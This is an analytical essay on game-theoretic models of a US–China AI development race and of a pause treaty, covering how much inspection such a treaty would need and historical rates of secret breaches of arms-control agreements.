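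Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the AI safety institutes founded since. These are signs of concern, but C is a ratio that rises only if leaders' fear of catastrophe grows faster than their estimate of the prize, and summit declarations are weak evidence of that.

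### Players and payoffs

Most of these models treat each country as a single player with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues concede that real decisions come out of many smaller contests, such as the American presidential election every four years, and that these can favour choices that harm the country in the long run. Companies also have their own incentives. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms and finds that above a certain market size they race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them. Two governments could therefore be in a trust dilemma while their firms are in a worse situation, and an agreement would have to restrain the firms as well.

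Adding options to a game can also change its outcome. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. It finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although cooperation would produce the highest economic growth.

The assumption that both sides know and share the payoffs may be the least realistic. Suppose, with the payoffs from the LessWrong example, that American leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and Chinese leaders put it at 5%. The Americans would hold back if China did, but China would race either way, so the Americans would race too. One government with a low estimate is enough to prevent restraint. Evidence that both sides accept about the danger could therefore matter more than either side's private conviction.

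None of these models can supply a value for pR, because each takes the danger of haste as an input, such as Roussel and colleagues' 15% or RAND's c. They can show that hostility or a bigger prize makes a race more reckless, and how bad a catastrophe would have to be before restraint became stable. Where a game has two equilibria, the model also does not determine which one the rivals will reach.

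### Would the winner dominate?

The temptation to race depends heavily on how much the winner gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma column above and revise them twice. They first lower the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose much of their value if the pressure to keep up prevents a developer from stopping when a system fails them. This revision makes a mutual race worse, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

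Their second revision lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. AI may improve in many small steps, none of which lets its owner dominate a rival one step behind. An actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but rivals have ways to stop the gap from growing that large. They can steal the finished model, since AI companies' security is generally thought to be far too weak to stop a determined state. They can also sabotage or bomb data centres if they are about to lose.

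Because racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the narrow sense that, on their numbers, racing is no better than holding back if the rival also holds back. Racing is still better if the rival races, so a country with the slightest doubt about its rival should still race. Their case needs racing alone to be worse than mutual restraint, as it is for Katzke and Futerman. Their point that one country's racing may provoke the other's could still make restraint the better choice.

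Those who expect a decisive advantage reply that progress will not stay gradual. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, wrote in 2024 that a lag of months could become permanent. Once AI systems can improve AI, a small lead could become enormous within months, and he considers any arms-control agreement in that period extremely unstable. Ash adds that a country cannot retaliate by starting its own project after the other side has switched on a working superintelligence.

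Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such an explosion would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result, in which case no country would hold the advantage. This weakens the case for racing but doesn't disprove Aschenbrenner's claim, because a leader that did keep control might still dominate everyone else. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that an advantage is decisive only if capabilities leap ahead very quickly, since rivals could match or interrupt slow progress. They add that control is hardest to keep during such a leap.

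If they are right, an analyst who raises the estimate of dominance should also raise the estimate of catastrophe. In the high-danger world, raising the leader's D from 30 to 90 lowered its break-even chance of a decisive violation from 56% to 46%. If the same leap in capability also raised the chance of catastrophe in a race or after a violation from 20% to 30%, the break-even chance would fall only to 54%.

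## Models of an agreement that can be broken in secret

Most race models leave out inspectors. Inspection games add them, so a government tempted to cheat has to weigh what it would gain against the chance that the other side finds out in time.

### The simplest inspection game

Suppose a government would gain 0.7 units by breaking an agreement unnoticed and lose 1.5 units if the other side caught it in time. If the chance of timely detection is p, cheating is worth 0.7(1 − p) − 1.5p on average, while complying is worth 0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when:

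p > gain / (gain + penalty)

In this example the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Inspectors can miss two out of three breaches and still deter cheating, because the penalty is about twice the gain. If the gain were ten times the penalty, they would have to catch 91% of breaches.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives this condition for arms-control treaties in general. It assumes that inspectors would rather see a state comply than catch it cheating, so an inspectorate that never finds a violation may be fully successful. Research on inspection games began in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game theorists to study inspections. It later spread to auditing and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996)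 describes the aim as finding an inspection scheme that leads the other party to comply, even though that party would plan any violation strategically.

A strategic violator can exploit a predictable schedule. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes early work by Dresher and Kuhn in which an inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover and the violator can count the visits. Suppose the inspector has one visit for two months, and a breach is worth 1 to the violator if the inspector misses it and −1 otherwise. If the inspector always came in the first month, the violator could cheat safely in the second. The inspector's best plan is to come in the first month a third of the time, and even then the violator gets away with a breach four times in nine. A treaty with a fixed quota of inspections has this weakness if the inspected side can tell when the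 quota has run out.

Inspectors also have to keep inspecting when nothing seems wrong. Kolokoltsov and his colleagues describe a simple game in which a violator gains 2 if not inspected and loses 1 if inspected, and the inspector loses 1 by inspecting a compliant party. If nobody ever cheated, the inspector would stop inspecting, and cheating would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the inspector therefore inspects two thirds of the time and the other party cheats a quarter of the time. Raising the penalty from 1 to 4 leaves the rate of cheating at a quarter, because the inspector responds by inspecting only a third of the time.

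False alarms cause the same problem, since an inspector who expects compliance can avoid them by not looking. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can solve this problem by announcing a level of checking in advance and credibly committing to it. A treaty can provide that commitment by fixing how thorough inspections must be, so that neither government can relax them when relations improve.

Detection also has to come early enough. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) introduced a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected without defeating the agreement's purpose. The response window is the same idea applied to a breach that could become decisive. In one of Avenhaus's models, a thorough check at the end of each year always finds a breach, and the violator's gain grows for as long as the breach lasts. With no other visits, deterrence requires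 a penalty of at least a full year's gain. If false alarms are ignored, an extra visit that never misses a breach halves the required penalty, because inspectors can make it after six months and no breach can then last longer than that. An extra visit that misses half of all breaches reduces the required penalty to two thirds of a year's gain.

### When inspection exposes a state to attack

In these games, inspections can harm a compliant state only through false alarms. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that real states face a much greater danger, because an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, no agreement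 is possible.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that could respond with war or its own arms build-up. If inspections revealed nothing useful in a war, the two could always make a deal, however quickly the first could arm and however slowly the second could respond. If detection were certain, the second state would learn of any build-up immediately and be no worse off than without a deal. Since both sides would also save the cost of arming, monitoring would not have to be perfect. In this model, then, fear of cheating rules out an agreement only if there is also a reason to refuse inspection. The result assumes that enough access can make detection nearly certain, which is more plausible for missiles than for software.

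Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding something. A government that refused to open its AI laboratories might likewise be protecting secrets unrelated to any breach.

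Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how depleted its military stocks were. A large data centre is hard to hide, like a warship, but its chips, like those factories, can switch from serving ordinary customers to training a forbidden model.

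States can sometimes reduce the trade-off. During negotiations on the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty relied partly on a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, but both sides would have to trust it. In their theory, inspections are less risky where the sites are civilian and the press is free. That should make American data centres easier to open to inspectors than Chinese ones, but American companies also hold the models that a rival would most like to steal.

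The arms races in the three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the trade-off arose in important cases, but not how much of that spending it caused. The trade-off may also not explain why agreements become possible when they do. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

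### How much monitoring a pause needs

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint from November 2026, applies the inspection game to a 36-month pause in AI development. A leader and a follower six months behind both stop making their systems more capable but continue safety research, and either could resume in secret. For each country, survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out alone. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. With the chances of catastrophe given earlier (10%, 20% and 40% when neither, one or both advance), a country's payoffs are:

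| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out while its rival pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma without monitoring. With monitoring, a violator gains 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 − 2.5) and loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time and restarts the race (2.5 − 1.0). The simple inspection game has the same gain and loss, so the threshold is again 32%.

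If there is a breach, inspectors discover it at random, at an average rate of m discoveries a month, so their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). At the start of the pause the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so w is 12, and the least monitoring that deters a breach is 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average. Each unit of m would lower each country's payoff by 27. Because cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither country would accept more than 0.056 discoveries a month (1.5/27). An agreement is possible as long as the least monitoring that deters a breach is no more than the most that both countries will accept.

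Even then, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. The model can therefore show only that an agreement could hold, not that it would. The detection threshold is also sensitive to the invented payoffs. If control were worth 5 instead of 4, the threshold would rise from 32% to 39%, and inspections designed to meet the 32% threshold would no longer deter cheating.

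Gan's costs include the resources spent on monitoring but not the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. At the start of the pause, cooperation is worth 1.64 after each country has paid for enough monitoring, compared with 1.0 for racing. Either country would refuse to sign if inspections exposed secrets worth more than 0.64 to it.

### Why the response window shrinks

A follower six months behind a frozen leader needs 12 months to catch up because the leader's ideas help less as the gap closes. Those ideas account for 81% of the follower's progress at first, but the follower has to do the last part of the work itself.

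Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore runs faster and closes the same gap in less time. The leader's visible lead is unchanged, but the leader has less time to respond.

| Month in which the breach begins | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (discoveries a month) | Value of cooperation after paying for it |
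|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter a breach at month 24, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the agreement's benefit to each country. A fixed standard of detection would fail even sooner. Finding a breach ten months after it began would be soon enough at the start of the pause, but too late if the breach began in month 12.

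The last date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, the agreement can last until month 31.8, after which the pause would end before a new breach could succeed. At double the cost, the agreement can't begin, because deterrence would require a window of 13.8 months and the follower needs only 12 to catch up. The last date would move from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if the leader took one month to restart its programme after a breach was discovered, and to month 10.9 if it took two. It would also fall to month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months instead of six.

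In this model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows. A treaty that froze the stock of chips as well as the training of stronger models would keep the window from shrinking, though people would lose the services the extra chips could have provided. Plan A's proposal to destroy the added chips if the deal breaks down would help less here, because a secret violator could use the chips until it was caught.

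Requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader could also extend the agreement. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this requirement lowers the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and moves the last date to month 25.5. Inspectors would have to verify the research too, but the agreement would still last longer than before if verification raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

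The game covers one round of decisions at a time and leaves out repeated reviews. A government that expects many future rounds has more to lose by cheating, which could make an agreement easier to sustain. But Gan also assumes that every discovery is public and true. False alarms, or evidence that one side could not reveal, would make an agreement harder to keep.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

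The lead gives the leader time to respond, so the agreement ends sooner when the lead is smaller. The table shows Gan's variants at the original monitoring cost.

| Rivals | Window at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, 41% from the leader's ideas | 7.6 | 2.5 |
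| Follower six months behind, equal computing power, no help from the leader's ideas | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal in capability and computing power, 12-month lead decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal in capability and computing power, 9-month lead decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Equal in capability and computing power, 6-month lead decisive | 6.0 | Never |

If the rivals are equally capable, either one moves ahead as soon as it starts cheating. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter a breach. The last three rows therefore assume that a violator's lead becomes decisive only after it has made as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in its first 12, 9 or 6 months.

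When the follower has as much computing power as the leader, monitoring matters more, but an agreement isn't always ruled out. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with that follower could at least begin.

Kokotajlo suggested that the United States might want a deal more if China caught up. In Gan's model, this would leave less time to respond to a breach. A government that waits until it is losing its lead may therefore want an agreement more but find it harder to enforce.

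Unequal prospects also affect the incentive to cheat. If the leader would gain 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it falls to month 2.9. The pause preserves the follower's smaller share, so the follower has less to lose by breaking the agreement. In the decision tree, by contrast, a follower that expected to lose the race could tolerate much cheating by the leader. A weak follower may therefore be both the party most willing to sign and the party most tempted to cheat.

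### When the threat to race is empty

Deterrence depends on the violator believing that its rival will restart. In the main example, a country that discovers a breach gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so the threat is credible. But the game assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, compared with 80% in Gan's simulated scenario. At 80%, with his other inputs unchanged, a race would be worth −0.2 and waiting would be worth at least 0. The leader would then rather accept the follower's dominance than start a race that would probably destroy both countries, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower.

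Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. When Gan uses the risks from his own scenario, the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. If the leader's programme alone carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation then adds so little value that the agreement can hold only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

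Aarne and Petrie reach the opposite conclusion about a very dangerous race. By their formula, a government that values winning at 1.5 times mutual compliance should never cheat if the race carries more than a one-in-three risk of catastrophe, even if it is sure to win whenever catastrophe is avoided. (The threshold in their text would be two thirds here, but their inequality implies one third.) The conclusions differ because Aarne and Petrie assume that the other side always joins the race after discovering a violation. In Gan's model, the other side can decide not to, so the violator may face only the smaller danger of advancing alone. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their result is unrealistic when the violator is almost certain to win, because it could use some of its lead to make its system safer.

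A high estimate of the danger can therefore make a treaty both more valuable and harder to enforce. Governments might need a response to cheating other than racing, such as sanctions or destroying the secret data centre, that they would still be willing to use if they expected a race to be disastrous.

### Deterring a breach is not the same as stopping it

At the 32% threshold, 68% of attempted breaches would still succeed. A government might attempt one because its leaders value control more than the inspectors assumed, or because they overestimate their ability to hide it. In the decision tree, if every undetected breach is decisive and collapses are ignored, the agreement has a lower expected loss than the race in the high-danger world when the chance of an attempt is below about 82%. In the low-danger world, that chance must be below about 17%, even if delay causes no loss.

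Keeping the success rate of breaches low takes far more monitoring than deterring them. To hold the rate to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would need 0.19 discoveries a month, six times what deterrence requires. Each country would have to pay 5.2 units for a benefit of 1.5. The most monitoring that both would pay for gives a 49% chance of detecting a breach in time, so about half of breaches would still succeed. Both countries would accept the monitoring needed for a 10% success rate only if it cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

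A government that doubts its rival's judgement should insist on more monitoring than deterrence requires, even though the extra would waste money against a perfectly rational rival.

Chips that enforced the rules themselves would make a breach harder to carry out, but more damaging if it succeeded, and perhaps more likely to be decisive. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state that found a way around such controls could advance while its rival's chips were still bound by them.

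### Whether the danger ends with the first arrival

Even a perfectly kept pause may only postpone the danger. In Gan's simulations, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe if the danger ends with the first arrival, but a 79% risk if the follower's programme then runs to completion. A race carries risks of 80% and 99% in the same two cases, so the pause lowers the risk by 73 percentage points in the first case and only 20 in the second.

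The difference is so large partly because Gan assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. The follower can still cause a catastrophe after the leader has finished safely. If the leader intervened to stop the follower's programme, the follower might see that as the dominance by its rival that it had signed the agreement to avoid.

In the high-danger world, the follower's expected loss was 36.8 in a race and 8 under a kept agreement that left neither side dominant. If the leader were certain to dominate after the pause, the follower's expected loss under the agreement would rise to 36.5, so it would have almost no reason to sign and little reason to comply if it did.

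Better safety work by the follower would reduce the need for anyone to intervene. Gan does not report results for this variant under a mutual pause, but he does report them for a case in which the leader pauses alone for 12 months while the follower runs to completion. The probability of catastrophe in that case is 94% if the follower learns about safety at its usual rate, 62% if it learns as fast as the leader, and 47% if it keeps its usual rate but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. All these figures depend on the scenario's 75% risk for the leader's own programme, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Within that scenario, an agreement that required the two countries to share safety research could remove more risk than one that only required them to pause.

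## What past arms control shows about cheating

Past treaties provide some evidence about how often states cheat, how soon others find out, and whether secret breaches prove decisive. But there are few cases, most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, and the accusations usually come from the accused state's rivals.

### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks that Kennedy revived in 1963 had begun in 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), scientists from both blocs met in the summer of 1958 to work out how to detect secret tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But instruments could not always tell a small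 underground explosion from an earthquake. Washington therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, while Moscow regarded the inspectors as spies.

The United States usually asked for 20 inspection visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. By February 1963, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Washington had come down to seven, while Moscow said it might accept two or three. War on the Rocks notes that neither side's number came from a technical expert; each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept.

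If 20 visits covered a fifth of the tremors, there were about 100 a year. Suppose ten of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would find at least one test 27% of the time, and seven visits 53%. Under the deterrence condition from inspection games, three visits would deter such a programme only if the penalty for being caught was at least 2.7 times the value of the tests. With seven visits, a penalty of 0.9 times their value would be enough. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but under either quota they would probably have missed a single test.

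Burr and Montford add that new American data, which turned out to be misleading, had made tests seem harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the scientists had said. So Washington was demanding inspections partly to solve a problem that was smaller than it thought. Khrushchev had his own reason to refuse them. If inspectors had come, he wrote in his memoirs, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

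In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out any inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. The superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, but underground tests became routine. The treaty's good compliance record is weak evidence about agreements that are harder to verify, because the negotiators had left out the activity that was hardest to verify.

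The earlier moratorium ended with an open Soviet withdrawal, a possibility that few critics of the talks had emphasised. American officials worried in 1961 that the Soviet Union was testing in secret, but on 30 August it announced that it was resuming tests. A series of tests takes months to prepare, so the preparations must have begun while the moratorium was still in force. Testing was then more frequent than before the moratorium. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, or over 100 a year, compared with about 39 a year for all three powers between 1953 and 1958.

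### How long breaches stayed hidden

The table lists six well-known breaches. The starting dates are approximate, and governments sometimes knew about a breach before they announced it.

| Breach | Began | Exposed | Source of the exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1989 | A defector | A large arsenal, never used in war |
| Soviet radar in Siberia | 1979 | 1983 | American satellites | Moscow dismantled it unfinished |
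| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | Inspectors, after a war | No bomb |
| North Korean plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | International inspectors | Bombs, first tested in 2006 |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence | Enriched uranium, no known bomb |
| Russian cruise missile | 2008 | 2014 | American intelligence | A new missile and the end of a treaty |

Even the quickest exposures took about three years, and the median was five. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the response window starts at 12 months and shrinks, so detecting a training run at the historical pace would take far too long. But past violators also needed many years to build anything useful, so detection after five years could still be early enough for a project like a radar.

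The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest example of successful concealment. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union breached it with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments strongly suspected a breach but had no proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

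A ban on biological weapons is hard to verify because the equipment used to make them also has innocent uses. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents and may be in a factory full of commercial secrets. Later negotiations to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly for this reason and partly because of disputes over biodefence and export controls.

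Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian material to make them. For many years they mainly inspected sites that states had declared. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* says that this system largely missed Iraq's programme. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies* says that inspections revealed it, but those inspections took place after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when inspectors had much broader powers.

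The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, also counts North Korea as a success for detection, because inspectors caught it cheating in 1992. But North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Other governments had 14 years to respond, but detection helped little because war was too dangerous and milder measures did not work.

In most of these cases, the evidence of cheating came mainly from sources other than treaty inspectors. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that Iran declared Fordow in September 2009, after Western intelligence had discovered it. The most detailed record of Iran's earlier weapons work was stolen. According to FDD (2019), a hawkish Washington think tank, Israeli agents took 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs from a Tehran warehouse on the night of 31 January 2018. Most of the work described in these files had ended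 in 2003. An estimate of the chance of detection that counts only a treaty's inspectors would therefore be too low, though spies may find the evidence 15 years late.

Some accusations of cheating remain unresolved. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that American officials allege China carried out a secret nuclear test in 2020. Whether analysts count this as a breach depends on how much they trust those officials.

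### Treaties that ended in the open

Between the wars, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their navies by treaty, beginning in Washington in 1922. There was some cheating, such as when Italy and Japan built cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. But the system ended when Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Japan began building its giant Yamato-class battleships in 1937, after the limits had lapsed, so it gained far more from leaving the treaties than from cheating on them.

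The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 under close inspection. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile some years later. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The missile was useful to Russia but did not allow it to dominate any other country. The timing suggests that inspections had helped prevent cheating, though relations had also worsened by the time Russia began testing.

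The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, choosing a missile and counting the warheads on it. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but inspectors could still count them. While the inspections lasted, the United States repeatedly reported that Russia was complying. The inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 after Donald Trump declined Vladimir Putin's proposal to respect its central limits for another year.

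In a paper on Moscow's compliance since 1984, the U.S. State Department argued that Russia disregards some of its obligations when it sees the relationship as adversarial, which is when arms control is most necessary. The warning is relevant to any treaty between rivals, although it comes from one of the parties. China could draw a similar lesson about the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) records that the first Trump administration withdrew from the INF Treaty and from the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights. The INF withdrawal followed a Russian breach, but a Chinese official would still have to consider whether an AI treaty could survive a change of U.S. administration.

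Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, scored 19 agreements from 0 for failure to 1 for success, based mainly on how long each was effective and whether its parties later fought. The average score is 0.64. But many of the successes demilitarised an island or kept the peace after a small war. Only five of the 19 were negotiated limits on the arsenals of rival great powers: the Washington and London naval treaties, the Anglo-German naval treaty, the INF Treaty and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. These five have an average score of 0.28, and all have ended, after lasting 14 years on average.

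One of the five, the INF Treaty, scores above one half. That count would have fallen to zero if Lippert had judged the INF Treaty slightly more harshly, and risen to two if he had been slightly kinder to the treaty on conventional forces, which he found difficult to assess. The scores are also a poor measure of cheating. Germany respected the Anglo-German treaty, partly because it could not build ships fast enough to break it, yet the treaty scores 0. The 2008 peace plan for Georgia scores 1 although Russia violated several of its terms. The Minsk agreements on Ukraine score 0 despite a monitoring mission of more than 1,000 people.

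Arms-control agreements have more often ended in open collapse (c in the decision tree) than in decisive violation (v). A government comparing an AI treaty with a race should therefore pay at least as much attention to where it would stand after a collapse as to its chances of catching a cheat.

### Whether treaties change what states do

Statistical studies compare treaty members with non-members to try to estimate how states would have behaved without a treaty, which case histories cannot show. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a review by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who found 13 such studies. In six of them, membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was associated with less proliferation. The other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

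The main difficulty is selection, because states choose whether to join. Suppose 85 states have no interest in nuclear weapons, while 20 others each have a 10% chance of pursuing them in any year, whether they sign or not. If 80 of the uninterested states and 10 of the others join, members pursue weapons at a rate of 1.1% a year and non-members at 6.7%. The treaty looks very effective even though it has changed nobody's behaviour.

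Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to remove this effect in their 2016 study. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. The treaty also appeared to reduce the chance that a state acquired nuclear weapons.

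These numbers are almost the same as in the example where the treaty does nothing, so the study's persuasiveness depends on whether the matching captured each state's real interest in nuclear weapons, not on the size of the gap. States have good reason to hide that interest, and a government that wants a bomb may look just like one that does not. Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers the study the most credible estimate so far but thinks the question may be impossible to settle statistically. There have been few nuclear programmes, their dates are uncertain, and recoding a handful of events has changed the findings of earlier studies.

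Even if the estimated annual rate of 1.14% is right, it mostly describes countries that were not in an arms race with a superpower, so it is a poor guide to what the United States or China would do under a treaty that stopped their most valuable industry.

Violations are also hard to count. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, from Uppsala University, records arms-control agreements, the states that joined them and their withdrawals. Withdrawals are easy to count because states announce them, but nobody can list breaches that remain secret. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* covers 253 plants capable of enrichment and marks those that states may have built in secret, but it can include only plants that somebody eventually found.

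Studies of enforcement are biased toward cases where cheating occurred. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) examined four cases, including North Korea and an illegal radar, and chose them partly because the violations were not in dispute. This is a sensible way to study how governments respond to cheating, but it cannot show how often cheating happens. Failed negotiations also matter, because if governments reject treaties they expect a rival to break, the signed ones will have a better record than a randomly chosen proposal would have had. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists agreements that states have proposed since 1945 as well as those that took effect.

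### A base rate from six treaties

An analyst could estimate the chance that a great power would attempt a serious secret breach from the base rate, which is how often such breaches occurred in similar cases. Six limits on great-power weapons could serve as the cases: the interwar naval treaties, the 1963 test ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty on missile defence (which the Siberian radar violated), the INF Treaty and New START. A great power seriously breached three of the six, so the base rate is 50%.

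This number depends heavily on which violations count as serious. Including the overweight cruisers raises it to 67%, while excluding the radar, which never worked, lowers it to 33%. Counting countries instead of treaties changes the result even more. Of the roughly 190 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, about five are known to have run secret weapons programmes, which is less than 3%. The six treaties are the better comparison for an agreement between the United States and China, but six cases are too few for a precise estimate.

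The other two factors in v have even less evidence behind them. Of the three serious breaches, only the biological programme clearly escaped detection for long enough to succeed, which gives a rate of one in three. That programme did not bring the Soviet Union a lasting advantage, but one case cannot prove that undetected breaches are never decisive. An analyst might therefore use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary decisive breach and one imaginary indecisive breach to the count. The estimated chance that an undetected breach is decisive is then one in three, and v is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 6%.

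In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) predict that China would cheat on an AI treaty as Germany did on the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. Germany secretly evaded Versailles in the 1920s, and by 1940 it had conquered France. If the analyst adds Versailles as a seventh treaty and counts the German breach as undetected and decisive, there are four breaches in seven treaties, two of them undetected and one of those two decisive. With Laplace's rule, v rises to 4/7 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 14%.

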